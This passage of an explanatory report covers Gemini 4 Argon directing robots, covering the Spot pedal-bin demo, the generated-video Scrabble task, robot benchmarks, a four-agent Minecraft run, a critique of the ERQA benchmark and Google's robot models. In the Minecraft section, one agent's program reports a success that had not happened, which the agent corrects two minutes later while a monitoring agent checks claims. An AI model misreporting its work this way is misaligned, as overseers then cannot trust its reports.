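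Astra completed 75.1% of attempts in which no action failed and 40.3% of those with one or two failures, though part of that gap probably comes from harder tasks producing more failures. Poor grasps were the most common problem, while handling the wrong object accounted for only 0.2% of failed actions. If Argon is similar, it will usually choose the right object, and most of its trouble will come from grasping it.

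### Spot and the pedal bin

Spot had to collect two soda cans and drop them in a bin that opens with a foot pedal, although the caption to Rao's video describes only one can. The robot has three joints in each leg and six in its arm. It had to hold the lid open by pressing the pedal with its front right foot while its hand released the can.

Spot has to lean back and to the left before it lifts its front right foot. A robot standing still stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area between its feet. Four feet form a rectangle, with the centre of mass near the middle. When the front right foot lifts, the other three form a triangle whose long side runs from the front left foot to the rear right foot, through the middle of the rectangle. Without the lean, Spot would be on the verge of tipping.

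The arm makes this worse because it has to reach forward over the bin. If the arm and the can make up 8 of the robot's 40 kilograms, moving their centre of mass 30 cm forward moves that of the whole robot 6 cm forward. The pedal supports some weight once the foot is on it, but the foot could slip off, so the safest plan is to stay balanced on the other three feet.

Practicing with the simulated bin was a good way for Argon to find a lean that leaves some margin for error. The simulation didn't have to be exact, because Spot can correct small errors in its balance while it stands.

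One checking agent had to approve the foot's position before Spot pressed the pedal, and the other had to approve the hand's position before Spot released the can. A separate agent can help because it has only one question to answer and no plan of its own to bias the answer. But if both agents run on the same model and receive the same unclear picture, they can easily make the same mistake. The second check happens while Spot is standing on the pedal, so the robot's own software has to keep it balanced until the answer arrives.

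It is unclear how much of this Argon worked out for itself. The prompt refers to an existing "spot-mobile-manipulation" skill, a package of instructions and code an agent can use when needed. If that package already included a three-legged stance, Argon only had to adapt it to the bin through practice. Otherwise, Argon developed a new movement for a real robot, which would be much more impressive.

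### Spelling A-R-G-O-N in generated video

The third demonstration took place in video generated by Gemini Omni, a Google model, with no physical robot, table or tiles. Rao uses Omni as a world model, meaning that it predicts what a scene will look like after an action. Argon had to get the hands in the video to arrange five scattered Scrabble tiles into the word ARGON.

Argon wrote a short description of the next movement, with a time for each part. Omni generated the video, and Argon examined selected frames before writing the next description. The finished video took 33 steps.

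Under the prompt's instructions for working with a video generator, Argon had to describe one simple movement at a time, keep idle hands out of the way, and say which parts of the table became empty when a tile moved. The last instruction is presumably there because a video model may otherwise leave a copy of the tile in its old place.

Checking after each step matters in a sequence this long. If each step worked 95% of the time and Argon couldn't correct mistakes, all 33 steps would succeed only 18% of the time. The demonstration is therefore reasonable evidence that Argon can follow a visual plan and repair it along the way. It doesn't show that Argon can move real tiles, because no motor carried out the commands and Omni may generate a successful grasp that would fail on a real table. A video model could still be useful for testing plans before a robot moves, if its predictions are accurate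 enough.

### What engineers supply

The arm and Spot could start without task-specific training because engineers had already prepared them. On the arm, engineers had to measure the camera's exact position and angle on the wrist, or the grid would be in the wrong place. An error of 2 degrees in the camera's angle shifts a point 20 cm away by about 7 millimetres. They also had to write the commands, the code to turn those commands into joint movements, and the test for a failed grasp.

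The commands include safety limits. `move_until_contact` has a `max_lag` setting, with a sample value of 12 millimetres. This probably stops the arm when the hand falls that far behind its intended position, a sign that something is in the way. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) also leaves emergency stops and collision avoidance to developers.

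The sample commands in the mug prompt may have helped Argon with the task itself. Two of them set an object down at the same spot, 24 cm out and 6 cm to the left, at heights of 1.5 and 7.5 cm. Those heights would suit a mug placed on the table and a napkin dropped into it. The numbers may be arbitrary, but if the engineers copied them from an earlier run on the same table, the prompt contained part of the solution.

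Written descriptions take work too. Boston Dynamics describes an earlier project in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 used Spot to tidy a living room. Engineers wrote small programs, or tools, for moving between places, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and placing objects. A tool description as short as "take a picture" didn't work well. The engineers had to explain, for example, that the front cameras are too low to show the top of a raised surface. Small changes in wording made a noticeable difference. The model could only use these tools, and Spot's own software handled walking and grasping.

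*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) measured how much a model depends on such preparation. Twelve models, mostly from 2025, wrote programs for seven simulated tasks. Success rates fell as the researchers replaced convenient commands such as "grasp this object" with the basic functions underneath. With basic functions and no examples, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of programs written by experienced roboticists. However, the roboticists could test and debug their code, while each model had one try.

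The mug demonstration was therefore zero-shot for the task, but it still required a well-prepared robot. Most of that preparation carries over to other tasks, since the same grid and commands would probably work for a spoon and a bowl. This saves much more work for a robot that does many different small jobs than for one that repeats the same job all year.

### From Code as Policies to Argon

The list of commands in Rao's mug prompt is headed "Code-as-Policies Primitives", after *Code as Policies* (2022), a paper by Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google. They gave a language model several written instructions, each followed by the robot code that would carry it out. When they added a new instruction, the model wrote code for it in the same style.

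The code could contain loops and decisions, such as moving right until the camera detects an apple. It could also turn vague words into numbers, so that "faster" became a higher speed. If the code called a function that didn't exist, the system had the model write it. Before any code ran, a checker rejected code that would import other software or execute hidden commands.

That model, OpenAI's Codex, processed only text, so separate programs had to detect the objects and give it their names and positions. By 2025 a general model could do more of this itself. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* describes Gemini 2.5 interpreting a scene and writing code for a robot, given only the robot's control commands.

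The other major change is that current models can decide what to do next after each result. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou et al., 2026) tested how much this helps on five simulated tasks, including pouring, folding clothes and stacking blocks. Using the same commands, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 either wrote a complete program in advance or chose each command after seeing the result of the last one. The programs written in advance succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts, and choosing step by step succeeded in 28. A program can include a plan for a dropped block, but the model writing it can't easily predict where the block will roll.

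Success also depended on how much each command covered. Across four models, success was 18% when the model specified every fingertip position and 53% when one command covered a whole motion, such as picking up a block and placing it elsewhere. An AI agent wrote these larger commands with some guidance from people, so engineers may not always have to write them by hand. The models didn't use the commands as well as a person did. The person succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, compared with 15 of 25 for the best model.

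An agent can do much better if it can test its program repeatedly before the final trial. In *ASPIRE* (2026), agents wrote and debugged programs for ten simulated tabletop tasks in which the objects' positions varied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.2%. Opus 5.5 took 51 minutes and about $18 per task, but a robot can reuse the resulting program thousands of times.

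### How often Argon succeeds

A video of one success doesn't show how often a robot fails, and Antipov points out that all of Google's published robot results come from its own demonstrations and internal tests. Two outside groups have since tested Argon on simulated robots.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested models on a simulated copy of a cheap 3D-printed arm, with tasks such as putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Argon succeeded 65% of the time when it wrote code for everything, and 77% when it left the grasping to a policy trained on recordings. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 67% and 85% of the time. In the second setup, Argon was the most expensive of the four models compared, at about $1.24 per attempt, while Sol cost $0.24.

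*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) is a much harder test, with 456 tasks and many kinds of robot. It leaves out tasks judged easy or already solved by a smaller model. Each model could move the robot directly, write a program or train a policy. Using only the robot's sensors, and usually with no chance to start again, Argon solved 24.1% of the tasks, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 33.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

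Argon solved 42.7% of a slightly smaller set when it had the exact position of every object and unlimited restarts. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, the restarts helped more than the exact positions. This supports the approach in the Spot demonstration, where Argon could fail in simulation before the real attempt.

The software around the model also affected the score. Argon solved 24% of the 456 tasks in Google's own Antigravity tool and 29% in OpenAI's Codex. Part of the difference may be because Antigravity ended the session whenever a content filter blocked one of Argon's replies. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between the scores could also be due to chance.

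| Test | Model | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, simulation | Four models | Chooses each fingertip position | 18% |
| Ge and colleagues, simulation | Four models | Chooses whole motions | 53% |
| *ASPIRE*, simulation | Claude Opus 5.5 | Debugs its program first | 99.2% |
| Hickok, simulation | Argon | Writes code | 65% |
| Hickok, simulation | Argon | Writes code, trained policy grasps | 77% |
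| Hickok, real arm | GPT-6.1 Sol | Writes code, trained policy grasps | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation | Argon | Robot's sensors only, simulation pauses | 24.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation | Argon | Robot's sensors only, simulation keeps running | 9.3% |

The tests' tasks differ too much to compare the results directly. Success rates also tend to be higher in simulation than on real robots. On the same 45 layouts, GPT-6.1 Sol with the trained policy succeeded 84% of the time in Hickok's simulation and 64% on the real arm.

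### The speed problem

The last row of the table covers 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents. Argon solved 15 of them when the simulation paused during Argon's reasoning, but only 5 when the simulation kept running.

Motors need commands much faster than a large model can write them. The software in Ge and colleagues' real-robot tests sent about 50 commands a second, so a model that takes three seconds to answer would be about 150 commands late. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) mentions Helix, a system for humanoids in which a slower vision-language model guides a fast policy that runs 200 times a second.

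The mug prompt shows why a lower-level controller has to carry out the movement. One sample command lowers the hand by up to 6 cm at 3 cm a second, stopping if it touches something, so the movement lasts at most two seconds. If Argon had to decide from the pictures when to stop, the hand could reach the table before the answer arrived. The arm's own software can stop it within a fraction of a second.

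A slow model can handle a mug if there is no hurry, because the mug stays where it is during long pauses. In Hickok's real-arm test, the median attempt with GPT-6.1 Sol took 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the fastest trained policies. The arm held still while the model computed.

One way to reduce the delay is to have the model write several steps at once. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), models that controlled a robot's joints directly succeeded 20% of the time, and 40% when they wrote eight steps at once. Another way is to use larger commands, which helped three of the four models in Ge and colleagues' simulated tests finish 1.3 to 1.5 times faster.

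The model can also spend less time thinking. Byrne and Xia describe a setting in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 that limits its reasoning. Short reasoning works well for finding an object in a picture, but harder problems need more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes another option, in which the model plans the next step while the robot carries out the current one.

For fast tasks, it is better to keep the large model out of the control loop. In 97% of the real-time attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled, the models wrote a program to control the robot. In a simulated football match between humanoids, some of the models trained a neural network to walk and play. Under the ordinary sensor-only conditions, every win came from a trained network rather than a walking program that a model had written by hand.

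A large model can also produce training data for a small one. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), models wrote programs for two simulated tasks with a gift box, using information about the scene that a real robot wouldn't have. The researchers trained a much smaller VLA on 1,000 successful runs, which raised its success rate from 0% to 53%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same success rate when it controlled the robot step by step, but it took 29 minutes per task, while the VLA took about two.

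### Twenty-seven hours in Minecraft

Short demonstrations reveal little about how Argon copes with a job that lasts all day. The best-documented example of a long job comes from a video game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four Argon agents into a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, usually considered the end of the game.

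The agents used a method much like the one for the robot arm. Each controlled a player by writing a short program, running it and reading the text it returned. Mineflayer, an open-source library, supplied basic actions such as walking, digging and attacking. The agents' instructions included no game strategy, and the agents divided the work themselves through the game's chat.

The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, using 2,783 programs. Their programs were running for only about two-fifths of that time. The agents spent the rest studying the output or preparing more code, so speed is a problem here too.

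Some of the agents' work was very good. One agent located an underground stronghold by throwing two objects that fly toward the stronghold, measuring their paths every 50 milliseconds, and calculating where the lines crossed. The result was 43 metres from the right room, which was more than a kilometre from the agents' village. The agents also shared fixes. Nineteen minutes in, one found a problem with Mineflayer's crafting command, and a function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs.

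Other parts went badly. About 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the players died 605 times. The dragon kept returning to full health, and the team didn't work out that crystals on nearby towers were healing it until about 21 hours into the run, after many hours of fighting. Most Minecraft guides explain this, and Faldor and colleagues note that Argon already knew a great deal about the game, but it evidently didn't apply that knowledge here.

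One agent's program reported a success that hadn't happened, and the agent corrected the report two minutes later. A fifth agent monitored the run and checked the players' claims against the game's records.

The run cost about $520 at Argon's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price. It was a single run on Easy difficulty, so it doesn't show how often a team like this would win. Two earlier projects also reported AI systems killing the dragon, but one relied on 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world where monsters don't attack.

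Minecraft was also much easier to work in than a robot's surroundings. Mineflayer gave the agents the exact position of every nearby block, even those behind rock, while a wrist camera can't show the far side of a mug. Each player died about every 11 minutes on average and then reappeared, whereas a humanoid that fell that often would soon need repairs.

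## What does a score of 87% on the ERQA benchmark measure?

Google's main figure for Argon's understanding of the physical world is its 87% score on ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering). Embodied reasoning means working out from pictures where things are, how they can move and what an action would do. ERQA tests this with 400 multiple-choice questions, without using a robot.

### How the questions work

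Google DeepMind introduced ERQA in *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025), the technical report on its first Gemini robot models. The researchers labelled every question by hand. They took some of the pictures themselves and got the rest from five existing collections, mostly robot recordings and first-person videos of people at work.

The questions cover spatial reasoning, trajectories, actions, the state of objects, pointing, matching several views of a scene, and the steps of a task. EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, lists an eighth category called "other". By default, EvalScope gives the model no solved examples and measures the share of answer letters it gets right. About 112 of the questions (28%) include more than one picture, and these tend to be harder.

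Here is an invented example of a trajectory question. A picture shows a robot hand holding a can in front of two wooden steps, with a yellow line running from the hand. If the hand follows the line, will the can end up on the lower step, on the upper step, on the floor in front of the steps, or behind them?

The end of the line in the picture could be on the upper step or on the wall behind it. To tell which, the model has to use evidence about depth, such as the size of the can compared with the step.

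A made-up multi-view question could show two identical mugs from above, with a dot on the left one, then show the same mugs from a camera on the robot's wrist and ask which one had the dot. If the wrist camera faces the other way, the left mug appears on the right. A spoon lying beside one of the mugs would make it possible to tell them apart.

In both cases the model only has to choose a lettered answer, but Argon had to supply a position and an angle when it directed a real arm to pick up a mug.

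### Scores from 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind tested the first models in February 2025. *ERQA+*, a paper by the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, reports the scores for later models in 2025. The paper critiques ERQA and introduces a harder replacement.

| Model | Date | Tested by | ERQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35.5% |
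| GPT-4o | February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | BAAI | 57.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | BAAI | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Late 2025 | BAAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google | 87% |

The two groups may have used different prompts, so a gap of a few points between their rows means little. The overall rise is much too large for different prompts to explain. Gemini 3 Pro got about 136 questions wrong, and Argon got about 52 wrong less than a year later.

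In July 2026, Hansen and Xu reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2 had the highest ERQA accuracy of the models they compared. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have launched since Argon's release, but none appears to have a published ERQA score above 87%.

For a while, ERQA was poor at telling models apart. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) found that most models scored between 40% and 50%, and that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, were less than three points apart. Stronger models have since spread the scores out, but if several of them reach 90% or more, ERQA will be poor at telling those models apart too.

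### Guessing and the margin of error

Random guessing would score 25% on ERQA if every question had four options, but it scores higher because, as the BAAI team points out, many questions have only two, typically yes and no. If a fifth of the questions had two options and the rest had four, guessing would score 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%.

A simple correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses correctly at a rate g, its score is

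s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With g at 30%, Argon's 87% becomes 81%, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental's 48% becomes 26%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35.5% becomes 8%. The raw scores therefore understate how close the early models were to guessing and how much models have improved since then.

The score also has a margin of error, because another 400 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 400), or 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.3 points either way. Argon's score on a very large set of similar questions would probably be between 84% and 90%. If Argon also scored 87% on the multi-picture questions alone, the margin for that score would be about 6 points.

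Suppose a rival scores 84%, which is 12 fewer correct answers. Both models answered the same questions, so the questions that only one of them got right help show which is better. If Argon alone was right on 16 and the rival alone on 4, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. For a split of 26 and 14, the figure is about 8%. Argon leads by three points in both cases, but the first split is good evidence that it is better and the second is weak evidence. Publishing each model's answers would let anyone make this check.

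### "Pure reasoning" and the rival models

Rao writes that Argon scored 87% "using pure reasoning" but doesn't define the phrase. It most likely means that Argon had no tools, such as code for enlarging part of a picture.

Tools can raise a model's score considerably. Graesser and Xu tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on reading gauges and other instruments. It scored 86% without tools and 93% with "agentic vision", which let it zoom in and run code to estimate proportions, halving its errors. Argon might also do better on ERQA with tools, at least on questions that depend on small details.

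A model's score can also depend on how much computing it does before answering. In the February 2025 tests, the researchers added an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental rose from 48.3% to 54.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 35.5% to 45.8%, moving from behind GPT-4o mini to ahead of it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) likewise reports that the ER 1.5 model's embodied reasoning improved when it used more computing to answer.

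Current models routinely reason before answering, but some reason much more than others. The testing company Artificial Analysis found in its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000, each at its highest reasoning setting. Those tasks came from the company's general intelligence index, so the ratio on ERQA could be quite different.

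Rao claims that Argon outperforms "every other frontier model" but gives the comparison only in a chart. The text of the post doesn't include the other models' names or scores, or the tools and reasoning budgets Google gave them. If Argon used twice as much reasoning as another model to score three points higher, a developer whose robot needs to respond quickly might well prefer the other model.

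### Leaked questions, wrong labels and shortcuts

ERQA is open source and has been public since March 2025, so its questions could have entered the training data of any later model, including Argon. There is no evidence that Argon memorised them, but memorisation can't be ruled out when the test is public.

The BAAI team also worries that models may have seen the pictures in older datasets. It describes most of the pictures as general scenes, such as street views, with only a few from a robot's or person's viewpoint. This differs from Google's account, and Google DeepMind's own list of sources is probably the better guide. Seeing a picture in training is less of a problem than seeing the answer, because the researchers wrote new questions for the old pictures.

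A model may also answer some questions correctly without using the picture. If a question asks whether a robot should put a full glass down before opening a door with the same hand, "yes" is probably right whatever the picture shows. When the BAAI team wrote its own test, it gave the questions to GPT-5 mini without pictures and removed those the model guessed correctly. Running Argon on ERQA without the pictures would show how much of the 87% depends on vision.

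A benchmark's answer key may also contain errors. *ReSTI* (2026) audited STI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about video, and found questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, as well as errors in coordinates and timestamps. It also cites ReVSI, a project that corrected object and geometry labels in another video test, VSI-Bench.

ERQA doesn't seem to have had an audit like these. Hand labelling probably reduced errors in the answer key, but people make mistakes too. If 12 of the 400 answers in the key were wrong, a model that understood every picture would score about 97%, and up to 12 of the 52 Argon answers marked wrong could be correct. Errors in the key mattered much less when the best models were getting 200 questions wrong.

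### Easier and harder versions

Two newer tests have nearly the same name, and the same model can score very differently on them. ERQA+ is the BAAI team's set of 800 questions. ERQA-Plus (Yang and Fernando, 2026) has 1,766 questions, and 630 of its 711 pictures are from the original ERQA.

| Model | ERQA+ (BAAI) | ERQA | ERQA-Plus (Yang and Fernando) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 41.8% | 81.9% |
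| GPT-5 | 45.0% | 59.3% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 57.3% | 66.0% | Not tested |

Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scores about twice as high on ERQA-Plus as on ERQA, although most of the pictures are the same. The ERQA-Plus questions must be much easier for it. GPT-4o wrote them and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, whereas people wrote ERQA's. A score of 87% therefore depends on how hard the questions are, and doesn't measure how much of the physical world a model understands.

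The BAAI team made its test harder by asking models to sort, match and count as well as choose from a list. It also removed questions that a group of weaker models all answered correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B was in that group, so its low score partly results from how the team chose the questions.

The results by category are more useful for robotics. On *ERQA+*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% at matching several views of a scene but only 38% at judging relative distances. It got 8 of 23 navigation questions right. A robot planner with those scores might recognise the right mug from every camera and still misjudge which of two mugs is nearer. Google has published only Argon's overall ERQA score, which doesn't show whether Argon has a similar weakness.

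### What the questions leave out

ERQA uses only still images, though some questions include several frames from a video. A question could test whether a model can tell if a cornhole bag is heading left or right of the hole, but not whether it knows exactly when the hand should let go. ERQA also can't test touch, such as feeling a mug start to slip.

A wrong answer on ERQA also has no consequences, whereas a robot's bad grasp can knock the mug over and make the next step harder. ERQA gives the model no chance to check its work and try again, which Argon could do at each of the 33 steps in the Scrabble demonstration.

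The robot's camera images may also be worse than the benchmark's. In October 2026, a simulated robot test called RoboColiseum compared Argon with three other general models using the same control software. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that visual noise and a partly blocked lens lowered all four models' scores.

新智元 also describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the researchers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands. An ERQA-style question that listed "by the handles" among its options would have contained the same hint.

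Conversely, some robot policies can control real robots but do badly on ERQA. Wizwand's *Embodied Reasoning on ERQA*, a table of published results, lists two such VLAs, π0 and π0.5, at zero, which is worse than random guessing. Their robot training probably left them unable to answer questions in text. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 40.8% when its training included pictures paired with text and zero when it didn't.

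### Do higher scores mean better robots?

Argon had the lowest overall score of the four general models in RoboColiseum, although Google ranks it first on ERQA. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%. All four did better than specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but worse than one such policy, Paimon, at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. Argon did very well at sorting parcels, a long task, so its position depends partly on the choice of tasks.

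Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a November test with a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep its notes and code for ten scored attempts in new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at adding a number on an abacus. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

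Results on these tests are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026. A system can therefore score near the top of ERQA while robots still can't do most of these tasks reliably.

Researchers have also tested the connection by turning question-answering models into robot policies. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the same small action network to nine VLMs, trained them on the same robot data and tested them in three simulators. Starting from a VLM worked better than training from scratch, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its success as a policy. Kosmos-2, an older model, beat the generally stronger Qwen2.5-VL in some environments.

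Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL further in skills such as pointing, judging depth and answering embodied questions. Improving these skills didn't reliably produce a better policy. The main bottleneck was the part of the model that processes images, and training that part on robot actions helped. Image features detailed enough to identify the left mug may be too coarse to guide a hand to its handle.

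Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training*. They found a strong positive correlation between scores on their benchmark, ERIQ, and success at manipulation. ERIQ's 6,052 questions come from real robot trials and include some about what went wrong and how to recover. Its pictures and questions are closer to the robot's job than ERQA's, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers, most of them at the robot maker AgiBot, built both the benchmark and the robot model, so a test by another group would be valuable.

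*Robobench* (2025) falls between these results. It used Zhang and colleagues' method to compare the embodied-reasoning scores of eight VLMs with their success as policies in two simulators. The scores were informative, but the most useful categories differed between the simulators. With only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and testing many categories makes a chance correlation more likely.

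Argon directs robots mainly through commands and code, so studies of VLAs may underestimate how much scene understanding helps it. When existing software handles the grasp, choosing the right mug and which side to approach it from is a larger part of the job. A better test of ERQA's value would be to have 20 or more general models control the same real arm with the same commands, then compare their success rates with their ERQA scores.

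## Does a general model replace specialised robot models?

Google has not replaced its specialised robot models with Argon. On 10 November 2026, four weeks after Argon's general release, the company launched Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new VLA for controlling robots' arms, hands and whole bodies. Argon helped to develop it.

Google may eventually not need a separate robot model. General models are getting better at directing robots, and some researchers expect robot learning to follow the same path as language models. The main arguments for keeping a separate model are about speed and physical contact, where Argon is weakest.

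### Google's robot models in 2026

Google released three robot models on 30 July. The main one, Gemini Robotics 2, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table, while this one also controls the legs. In one demonstration, Apollo 2 was given a single instruction and walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and put it in a bin on the bottom shelf.

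Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a planner. It takes in live video, sound and text, and answers in text or calls a tool, such as a VLA, a walking command or Google Search. During a long task, it might send the VLA an instruction to pick up a watering can, check the video until the can is in the robot's hand, and then send the next instruction.

The third model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer and needs no internet connection. Parada says it can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. If each takes a minute to record, one person could make 200 in an afternoon.

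| Model | Released | Takes in | Puts out | Speed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | July | Images and instructions | Motor commands | Robots still move slowly | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | July | Live video, sound and text | Text and tool calls | Some judgements in under a second | Any developer |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | July | Images and instructions | Motor commands | No network delay | Early-access partners |
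| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Text, images, video and sound | Text and code | Too slow to steer a fast movement | Paying developers and subscribers |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | November | Images and instructions | Motor commands | Finishes tasks 20–30% faster than an earlier model | Google's robotics partners |

Parada doesn't say how many motor commands Gemini Robotics 2 sends per second, but concedes that the robots need to move faster. Google's Hansen and Xu report that the planner, ER 2, finds key moments in a video about four times as fast as much larger models of similar accuracy.

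They also tested ER 2's planning with a VLA moving a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person steering the robot by remote control. Remote control is a good way to isolate the planner, because if a skilled person carries out every step correctly and the job still fails, the fault is probably in the plan. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three tests.

Argon competes more directly with ER 2 than with the VLAs. Argon and ER 2 are both vision-language models that can plan a job and call tools, and Google has used both to direct Spot. ER 2 is built to answer quickly during a task, whereas Argon can write a physics simulation and practise in it beforehand.

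Access also affects the choice. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that more than 100 trusted testers have access to the July models. Developers outside that group can use ER 2 or Argon but need other software to move the motors.

### What Gemini Robotics 2 could do

Gemini Robotics 2 was much better at some jobs than others. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google's results for Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands and the Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with two-fingered grippers.

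| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2 | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2 | Zip-lock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2 | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2 | Dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo | Sorting varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The two light-bulb results show how much physical contact matters. A bulb already in its socket stays lined up while the hand turns it. To screw one in, the robot first has to align the threads, and a bulb that starts crooked jams. A model can plan both tasks equally well and still be far worse at screwing a bulb in.

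The grippers' scores are mostly higher, but the two robots did different tasks. Each of Apollo's hands has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, for the policy to control, and the fingers often hide the object from the cameras, whereas a gripper mostly just opens and closes. The scores may also depend on how varied each test was. The Franka did worse at picking and placing than at precise insertion, which sounds harder, but the pick-and-place test included many more kinds of object.

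According to The Next Web, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind who wrote Google's post on Argon's robot demonstrations, said that true dexterity was still a distant goal and that robots learned far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. In the cornhole test that October, Apollo's throw improved after a few real attempts. But Argon was correcting a single throw, which is a much smaller achievement than a VLA learning a new hand skill as quickly as a person does.

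### What changed in Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline model's, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). These are relative gains, so a 30% improvement could mean going from 50% to 65%.

智东西 also gives results for individual tasks:

| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
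|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The table shows some of the largest improvements among the 200 tasks. Its smallest relative gain, on the mug task, was about 160%, well above the top of Google's range for whole types of task.

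Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, but the baseline in November scored zero on one. Google may have used a different robot, a harder version of the task or a model with less training, so the two sets of results can't be treated as one continuous record of progress.

A robot can also score zero on a task it nearly completes. If it pushes the toolbox lid almost shut every time, it scores 0%, and a slightly better final push could raise that to 93%. Folding trousers can go wrong at more points, because the cloth changes shape with every movement and an early mistake makes the later folds harder.

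Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity", but the results don't support that as a general description. Most adults can fold a pair of trousers nearly every time, while the robot failed more often than it succeeded. The pastry result may well be as good as a person's, though 智东西 doesn't report how many pastries the robot picked up.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

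Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz also tried version 2.5 on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the job as kitting, which means gathering parts in the order the line needs them. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of a bulk bin and put them in the matching containers. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the workflow, and version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

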